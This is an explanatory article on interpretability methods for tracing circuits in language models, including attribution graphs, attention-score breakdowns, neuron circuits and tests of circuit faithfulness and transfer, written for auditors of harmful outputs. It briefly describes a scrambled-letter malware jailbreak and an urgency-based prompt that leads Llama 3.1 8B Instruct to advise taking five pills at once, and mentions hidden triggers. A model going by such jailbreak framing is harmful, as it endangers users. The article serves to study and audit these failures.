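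They measured both problems on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Preventing scores from cancelling across positions changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, while repeating the same ranking on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Their position-aware version of EAP scores each connection separately at each position. It also scores connections through which a head at one position reads from another. For these, it recalculates the head's output with one query, key or value replaced, then multiplies the change by the gradient, much as AtP\* does. In tests on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, the resulting circuits matched the full model's answers with far fewer connections, and with orders of magnitude fewer on a task about which years can follow a given start year.

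Real prompts vary in length, so the fifth token of one prompt may have nothing to do with the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divided each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the start year, and compared scores span by span. They used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define the spans. It did better when they told it which tokens had high gradient-times-input scores, because this helped it decide which positions to keep separate. In the task about years, it used these scores to split the start year into its first two and last two digits, as the human-designed version did. Without them, it put all four digits into one span. Circuits based on the spans it defined with the scores were about as faithful as those based on human-designed spans.

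### Someone has to supply the contrast

Every method from a single patch to GIM compares the prompt with some alternative, and the result covers only what differs between the two. Nanda's pair shows how GPT-2 small handles the identity of the second name, but not how the model detects that the sentence calls for a name, because both prompts call for one. To find the signal about where the repeated name stood, Nanda suggests switching the order of the names in the first clause. Replacing the names with unrelated ones would test something different again.

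Choosing comparison prompts is harder for behaviours that matter more. Haklay and colleagues studied cases in which Llama-3-8B resolved a pronoun to the wrong profession because of a gender stereotype. They noted that one could write the comparison prompts in several ways, each of which would bring out different components. To avoid depending on one version, they replaced activations with averages over prompts that included both pronouns and both stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers. But they still had to suspect in advance that gender was the relevant feature.

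An auditor who has found a harmful answer can usually construct a contrasting prompt, for example by removing the sentence she thinks caused the answer. If she is right, patching can show which components responded to that sentence, but she needs separate tests to learn whether they do the same on other prompts. If the real cause is a phrase that appears in both prompts, patching will miss it, even if her measurements are accurate. Hidden triggers are even harder to study because she needs at least one prompt that contains the trigger, and finding one may take most of the effort.

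## Circuit tracing, and the attention it first left out

The AI company Anthropic introduced *circuit tracing* in March 2025. Unlike patching, it doesn't require a second prompt for comparison. It works backward from a token the model chose to the tokens of the prompt to produce an *attribution graph*. The graph's nodes are meant to be things a person can understand, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", instead of numbered heads and layers. But researchers have to train a second network to get these nodes, and the graph describes that network as much as the original model.

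### Replacing the MLP layers

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replaced the neurons with a *transcoder*, which learns to compute an MLP layer's output from its input using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are called *features*. In the *cross-layer* version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

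$$a^l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^l\, x^l), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

Here $x^l$ is the residual stream, $a^l$ holds the feature activations and $\hat y^l$ is the estimated output of MLP layer $l$. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the estimate plus a penalty for active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained one transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and another with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The first averaged 88 active features per token, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the second averaged 235, with an error of about 21.7%. To label a feature, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it and the output tokens it promoted.

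### Making the interactions linear

Even with the MLP layers replaced, attention weights and normalisation make the model nonlinear. Circuit tracing freezes both at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. It also adds an *error node* at every layer and position, which holds the difference between the MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's estimate. The resulting model matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, but only because the error nodes correct the transcoder's errors.

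The graph contains the prompt tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the paths between the two through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 2, a head at a later position attends to it with weight 0.4, and each unit the head copies adds 1.5 to the input of another feature. The edge is then 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. This is exact as long as the attention weight stays at 0.4, but in the real model, switching off the first feature might change that weight too.

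Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to one. With $\bar A$ for the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another along all paths is

$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes, though a pruned graph can still have hundreds.

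Since the prompt tokens are nodes, the same matrix also gives the auditor an input attribution, which is each token's total influence on the output. These scores don't show whether a token counted for or against the output, because the calculation uses absolute values. They also miss whatever a token does by directing attention, as ALTI-Logit's scores do. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph contained a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for its first letter. An auditor who relied on the token scores would probably have dismissed "National", which had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend.

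### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They grouped related features by hand and found a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed the "Texas" features.

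They then tested the path in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Some successful interventions are weak evidence. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their tests are almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two features, because the tests hold attention patterns fixed and the edge already measures the linear effect. The tests are more informative about effects that pass through several features and about changes to the final answer. The researchers also often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero did too little, and they usually reported results for the layers where the intervention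 worked best. These interventions show that the features can move the answer in the predicted direction, but not how much they contributed to it in the original run.

### How closely the graphs match the model

The hardest test is to run the model with the transcoder in place and no error nodes. When the 18-layer model was run this way, its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

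Two other scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. In a chain that runs from a prompt token through two features to the output, the second feature might supply 90% of the output's input, and the previous step might supply 80% of each feature's input, with error nodes supplying the rest. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt, here 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 58%. The *completeness score* is the average share of input explained at each step, weighted by the node's influence on the output, here 84%. So a graph can explain most of the input at every step even when much of the influence on the output can't be traced to the prompt.

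Ameisen and colleagues give these results for the 18-layer model, each on a single prompt:

| | Cross-layer transcoder | A separate transcoder for each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The cross-layer graphs are shorter because a single feature can stand for a computation that continues over many layers. This makes them easier to read but can hide part of the mechanism. In an analogy about capitals, the per-layer graph showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph omitted this interaction. The cross-layer advantage in replacement score also depends on the design. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), where features from all layers compete for a fixed budget of active ones, the cross-layer version scored only 0.04 higher than a per-layer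 version with the same budget, averaged over 100 prompts.

The scores don't show whether the transcoder computes its output in the same way as the model. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features in 20 prompts and measured the effect on later ones. The effects had a fairly good rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. They also made the same change in the replacement model and the original, and compared the results. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the error was already about 0.4 of the effect's squared size, and it grew considerably over the following layers. An auditor should therefore trust a short path more than a long one.

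Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say that their published examples are successes, and that even these cover only a small part of what the model does on those prompts.

Some of the failures matter for safety. Ameisen and colleagues tried a jailbreak that used scrambled letters to ask for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the features behind the refusal back to the prompt. Transcoders probably do worst on text unlike their training data, and many attackers use such text. The graphs also leave out inactive features. When Haiku answers a question about a person it knows, features for known people suppress the "can't answer" features. A graph of the answer wouldn't show this suppression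 unless the researcher already knew which inactive features to add.

Training a transcoder can take a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version with a larger transcoder. But researchers only have to train a transcoder once per model, and they can use ones that others have trained. The open-source library circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs from either type of transcoder and lets users intervene on the features.

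### Why "B"?

In many prompts, the main question is why a head attended to one position and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the token "B" in the list and to a feature active on the tokens after it. It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right.

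The same thing happened with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completed with "Sally". The graph led straight back to the earlier "Sally". Older work on small models had already explained how *induction heads* do this. They find an earlier copy of the current token, here "Aunt", and copy the token that followed it. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could look like a step backward in such cases, and call its graphs "essentially useless" where attention does the interesting computation.

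This happens because the method freezes the attention pattern, so the graph shows that information moved from "Sally" to the end of the prompt but not why. An auditor who wanted to know why a model picked a dangerous option from a list would have the same problem, because the graph might trace the choice back only to that option's letter.

### Breaking down an attention score

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing explanation. Before the softmax, an attention score is the product of a query and a key, and each is a linear function of the residual stream at its position. If one writes both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

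$$\text{score} = \Big(\sum_i f_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j g_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} f_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, g_j$$

Here $f_i$ are the parts of the stream at the query position, $g_j$ are the parts at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Besides features, both sums include a constant bias and an error term. Kamath and colleagues call the individual products *QK attributions*.

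Suppose a head at the end of the World War II question gives the tokens of "1945" a score of 4. With some made-up numbers, the products might be:

| Part of the query | "Correct answer" feature in the key | "Year" feature in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| "Multiple-choice question" feature | **2.5** | 0.3 |

Most of the score comes from one pair, so the head attends to this position mainly because the model has to choose an option and has marked this one as correct.

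The researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. For each edge, a *head loading* measures how much of it a particular head carried:

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

The vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$ belong to the source and target features, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations, and $O_h V_h$ describes what the head copies. The last factor is the head's attention weight between the two features' positions.

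This doesn't work well with transcoders, because an edge can span many layers and the number of possible paths through the heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore used *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), which reconstruct the residual stream itself from a few active features, at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer. However, edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may be harder to interpret or may apply only to the specific prompt. The researchers accepted this drawback because the alternatives they tried left too much of the graph to error nodes.

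### The "correct answer" features

For the World War II question, the head loadings pointed to a fairly small group of heads. Their QK attributions showed that these heads generally tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features in the keys on the tokens of option B. In two further versions, they also added these features to option A or option C. The model's choice changed with the features, so they seem to control which letter it gives.

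This explains how the model finds the letter of the answer it has marked as correct, but only partly explains how it decides that the answer is correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, and error nodes hid the rest.

In the explanation of "Aunt Sally", some heads at the first "Sally" attend to a title before a name and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the keys of the second group, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". This required changing 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

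QK attributions can also reveal mechanisms that researchers didn't expect. When asked to answer yes or no, Haiku says yes to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and no if "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Much the same "banana" features fed into both answers, but different heads carried the information. Some heads attend strongly to "banana" when the colour fits, and others do so when it doesn't. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums.

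Even with these additions, the method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions. If the scores for the three options are 4 for B and 0 for A and C, the softmax gives B a weight of 0.96. If A also has a score of 4, B's weight falls to 0.50, although the breakdown of B's own score is the same. Kamath and colleagues can calculate QK attributions for every position, including those that reduce attention, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that determined the final weights, so a person still has to look for them.

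### Making attention part of the replacement

Another approach replaces the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, a module with many sparsely active heads that is trained to replace an attention layer. Lorsa and transcoders together recovered the induction circuit in a two-layer model, but that model was too limited to show much else. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built such *complete replacement models* for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. As Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains, each attention node in the resulting graphs comes with the query and key features that contributed most to it. An auditor therefore needs no separate analysis to see why information moved, though so far only for a model much smaller than current assistants.

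Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that sets most attention weights in GPT-2 to zero. After this training, researchers needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution in ten pruned graphs. However, the explanation covers the retrained model, and an auditor can't assume that the model in use works the same way.

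### Circuits made of neurons

Some researchers doubt that transcoders are necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons, which takes no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders were clearly better than neurons, but they set weakly active neurons to zero in that comparison. Arora and colleagues argue that the comparison should have included all the neurons and selected among them by attribution score.

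*RelP* scores neurons using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that, unlike AttnLRP, treats the attention weights as constants. In a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the 200 or so highest-scoring neurons and replacing the rest with their average activations preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing only those 200 with their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller. RelP also did better than integrated gradients in almost every test, and it needed one backward pass instead of ten.

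They also traced the question about Dallas in the chat version of the same model. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital. Finding similar steps with two methods in different models is encouraging, but the close match is less impressive than it looks because the researchers picked fewer than a tenth of the neurons and knew the earlier result.

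*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared the replacement scores of neurons and transcoders on 30 prompts, with the same number of active units for each. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but another did not. So a well-trained transcoder may still produce a more compact graph, but neurons now seem a reasonable choice for an auditor who has no transcoder for the model. But neuron circuits still freeze attention, so a graph of the "Aunt Sally" prompt would have the same gap as before.

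### Labelling the graph automatically

A person has to group and label the nodes in all these graphs, and the labels can easily be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they at first took a feature for "a sum ending in 5", but it detected one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. They noticed the mistake only because they could check every two-digit addition, and no such exhaustive check is possible for a concept such as harm.

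*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for neuron circuits. It scores how much each prompt token contributed to each neuron's activation, and how much each neuron contributed to each likely output token. It then groups neurons whose scores are similar in both respects. One language model writes a description of each group, and the system rates that description by how accurately a second model can predict the group's scores from the description alone.

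The token scores are useful because the text just before a neuron's activation often doesn't explain it. In a sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers.

The researchers compared the automatic descriptions of eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit with a human expert's descriptions. For the tokens that activated a group, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.774 for the automatic descriptions and 0.779 for the expert's. For the effects on the output, it was 0.812 for the automatic descriptions and 0.648 for the expert's. But the system could choose the best of 20 attempts for each description, and the language model that did the scoring may have favoured descriptions written by another language model.

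They then used ADAG on a jailbreak of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The user complains about "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left and is in a rush, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. ADAG divided the neurons from about 150 versions of this prompt into 20 groups. The researchers switched off or doubled each group in the original prompt, generated 50 answers and asked another model which ones were harmful:

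| ADAG's label for the group | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing changed) | 28% | 28% |
| Pills safety redirect | **88%** | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | **90%** |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The two strongest results make sense. The word "pills" activates neurons that steer the model toward a safe answer, and "ridiculous" activates neurons that make a harmful one more likely. Across the prompt versions, harmful answers were also less common when the "pills" neurons were more active and more common when the "ridiculous" neurons were. This gives an auditor a part of the model to examine and a word to change in the prompt. However, switching off the "pills" neurons also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

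But two of the labels are misleading. Going by the labels, switching off "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful answers more common, but it eliminated them, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made them rarer, but it doubled them. An auditor would therefore need to run the interventions before relying on any label. ADAG also leaves QK attributions to future work, so it can link the word "ridiculous" to the harmful answer but can't explain why the attention heads attended to it.

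## Whether a circuit holds beyond the prompts it was found on

ADAG's neuron groups came from about 150 versions of one prompt about pills. To make a general claim about the model's medical advice, an auditor needs to know whether the same neurons matter when a user asks about insulin or alcohol. Several studies from 2026 tested how far circuits carry over to other prompts, but on much simpler tasks such as sums, grammar and the prompts about Mary and John.

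### Faithfulness, overlap and transfer

The usual test of a circuit replaces everything outside it, typically with activations from a corrupted prompt, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. If $m$ is the average logit difference, the *faithfulness* of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If the full model scores 3, the fully replaced model −3 and the circuit 1.8, then the circuit's faithfulness is 4.8/6 = 0.8.

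Researchers often compare two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either one. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. Researchers can instead compare what the circuits do by measuring *transfer*, which is how well a circuit found on one set of prompts performs on another.

### MIB and its current leaders

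The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, on which GIM did so well, scores circuits for tasks that range from indirect objects to school science questions. Researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, or a ranking from which the benchmark can build them. MIB then summarises their faithfulness in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

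Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections. Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size and another's have exactly 1. The first method scores better on CPR (1.5 against 1), but the second scores better on CMD (0 against 0.5). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) recommends CMD for explaining everything a model does in a task, including unwanted behaviour. CMD is therefore more relevant to an auditor, because a circuit that does better than the model has left out whatever causes some of the model's mistakes.

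In the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues describe, the entry with the best CPR averaged the scores of four existing methods. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) achieved the best CMD, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They recalculated the scores on different samples of the training prompts and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. Their CMD was between 0.01 and 0.08 on eight of nine combinations of model and task, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, worse than the 0.13 from ordinary EAP-IG.

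Later papers claim the lead for newer methods. Arora and colleagues report that, compared with the benchmark's original methods, RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1 and the second-best on the other two. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces MAttr, which learns its scores by training, and reports CPR values 46% to 343% above the runner-up's. But Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that MAttr's circuits often had a high CPR because they overshot the full model. Their method, JuntaLearner, beat MAttr on CMD using MIB's public test questions. MAttr therefore seems to lead on CPR. It is less clear which method leads on CMD, because beating MAttr doesn't show that JuntaLearner also beats the 2025 entries. The claims for MAttr and JuntaLearner also come from each method's developers.

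JuntaLearner scores sets of components together, and in some runs it holds later components at their original values so that they can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the main Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while replacing the backup heads that normally take over from them lowered it by 0.74. When compensation was blocked, replacing the main heads had the larger effect, lowering it by 1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backup heads.

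### Circuits that recur, and circuits that belong to one task

A circuit can score well on all of these measures without being specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they used 1,000 prompts and found one circuit per prompt, made up of the 10% of units with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

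*Consistency* is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. To measure *specificity*, Li and Subramani switched off a task's own circuit, then each of the other five tasks' circuits, and compared the losses in accuracy on that task. A gap of zero means that switching off another task's circuit reduces accuracy as much as switching off the task's own.

| Units in the circuit | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
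|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were stable but hardly specific to any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were whole MLP layers, which probably do general work that any task needs. If an auditor switched off such a circuit for refusals and the refusals stopped, she would still need to test unrelated abilities to rule out that she had just damaged the model.

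The neuron circuits were specific, and even with their low consistency, many neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. These models have between 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so 10% is at least 22,900, and 3.9% of that is about 900 recurring neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject–verb agreement. Switching off the recurring neurons usually reduced accuracy far more than switching off equally many random ones. The indirect-object task was an exception, because its accuracy didn't change when Li and Subramani switched off its neuron circuit.

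The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP layers overlapped by 0.23 on average for the same task, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Using learned features instead of neurons helped little, at least in Gemma-2-2B, where circuits of SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

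### One dataset, several mechanisms

Researchers usually average a connection's scores over a whole dataset before they choose the circuit, which makes sense only if the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens if it doesn't. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

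| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit worked on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture worked on both. At least one of the single-task circuits contained 98% of its connections, so it was mostly two mechanisms put together. A researcher who saw only its faithfulness scores would have had no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms.

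Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the number of people or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. For 136 pairs of variants, they tested each circuit on the other variant and counted the transfer as failed if faithfulness fell by more than the measurement noise. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

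When a circuit fails to transfer to a new kind of prompt, an auditor has good reason to test it separately on each kind. The failure is weaker evidence that the model uses a different mechanism for each kind, since the discovery method may have left out connections that the new prompts need.

### Different circuits for the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the mechanism should stay the same. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, part of which then repeats, and has to copy the word that came next the first time. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control set that mixed the bands. They then used ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if replacing them barely changes the output, to find 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion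 parameters.

In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with how common the words were. Circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, which made them look specialised, but circuits from different samples of the same band had an overlap of only 0.39.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences mattered by starting with the connections that all five conditions shared and adding those found in only one. The added connections did not help much more on rare words than on common ones, as they should have if they were specialised for rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.76 on the condition they came from and by 0.73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one. In every model but the smallest, the connections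 that appeared in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as the full circuits.

A test that never finds a difference would give the same result, so the researchers also trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. They first confirmed by ablation that these two rules relied on different parts of the network. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this clearly separate.

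The copying task also shows that a circuit can fail to transfer even when the mechanism is the same. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for more common words were smaller and left out connections that the others contained. Size can't explain the 86 one-way failures that Rai and colleagues found, because they compared circuits of equal size, but one-way failures evidently don't prove that there are two mechanisms. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

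The conclusion that there is one mechanism applies to copying in fairly small models when only word frequency varies. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave much the same result. But the circuits combined all token positions, so the study could not detect the kind of difference between positions that Haklay and colleagues found important.

### When the right circuit is known

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a faithfulness score can identify the better of two circuits of the same size. They used ten small models from InterpBench, a collection of partly synthetic models with known circuits, and four tasks for which earlier researchers had published circuits in pretrained models. The score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They counted a circuit as better if it gave the same answer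 as the full model on more held-out prompts. For one task, which asks for a later year, they counted valid answers instead.

The score often favoured the worse circuit. These are the error rates for pairs of circuits found by the same method, combined over EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a method that learns which connections to keep:

| What replaces the rest of the model | Pretrained models | Models with known circuits |
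|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activations | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Replacing activations with those from other prompts looks best partly because the held-out test did the same. With this replacement, choosing the worse circuit also lowered held-out performance on the pretrained models by only about 1 to 2 percentage points on average, depending on the discovery method, compared with up to 12 points when the score used zeros. Changing the metric mattered less than changing the replacement. Logit difference and probability difference gave error rates of 16.4% and 17.6% on the pretrained models, close to the original 18.0%.

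Geng and colleagues blame the replaced activations, which give the circuit's components inputs they would never get in the intact model. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking for 96 pairs, although they could try up to 50 sets of activations per pair and needed only one to work.

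Matching the full model's answers on new prompts, even perfectly, can't show that a circuit is the model's true mechanism. The known circuits matched the full model on 97.3% to 100% of held-out answers. EAP-IG's circuits did at least as well on average in all ten models, with scores of 99.7% or more. Yet EAP-IG found 25 to 30 different circuits for each model, and at most one of them could be identical to the known circuit.

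Some of these differences may be trivial. To run the known circuits in their test, Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component, including any that do nothing. Another circuit could drop those connections, keep different ones that also do nothing, and still carry out the same computation.

### Are circuits as underdetermined as token scores?

The impossibility theorems showed that models with opposite behaviour can have the same token scores. Circuits seem to have the reverse problem, since a single model can have dozens of circuits for the same task that pass the same tests. If so, an auditor who presents one of them as *the* mechanism has chosen it arbitrarily.

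Bayat Makou and colleagues would reply that the lists of connections differ but the mechanism may be the same. A model may carry the same information along several routes. A method that removes connections one at a time has to keep one of these routes, and small differences between prompts can determine which. Their results support this explanation for copying. They propose finding the circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

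But coarser comparisons can hide real differences too. Li and Subramani's circuits for unrelated tasks looked much alike at the level of heads and MLP layers. Coarse tests can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, as many studies do, the accuracy of the shared core in their largest model rose by 0.85. Most of that performance came from connections that ACDC had not selected for the core.

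Transfer tests are more informative than overlap at either level, because they measure what a circuit does on other prompts. An auditor studying harmful medical advice could find a circuit on questions about pills, then test it on questions about alcohol and insulin. To check specificity, she could switch it off and see whether the model can still do arithmetic. If the circuit passed both tests, she could claim it supports the behaviour on those kinds of question and isn't needed for arithmetic. She still couldn't claim it is the only mechanism behind the behaviour, or that a new jailbreak would work through it.

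## Which method finds the cause of known failures and planted triggers

An auditor usually starts with a wrong or harmful answer to a real prompt and has to find the cause. These prompts are rarely as tidy as the ones about Mary and John. The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two families of methods on such cases is *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* by Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They collected failures of small Qwen3 models on four public benchmarks and tried to explain each one with token scores. If the scores gave no clue, they looked at an attribution graph.

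### From a failed answer to a pair of tokens

Contrastive attribution needs one wrong token and one better alternative, but a failed answer can be hundreds of tokens long. Tan and colleagues chose the first token where the answer went wrong. Four language models each proposed a position, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for an alternative among the tokens that the failing model, or a stronger one, ranked highest at that position. They accepted it only if substituting it led to a correct answer. The failing model also had to give the wrong token a logit more than 1 higher than the alternative's, which makes the wrong token more than about 2.7 times as likely.

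Most failures did not meet these conditions:

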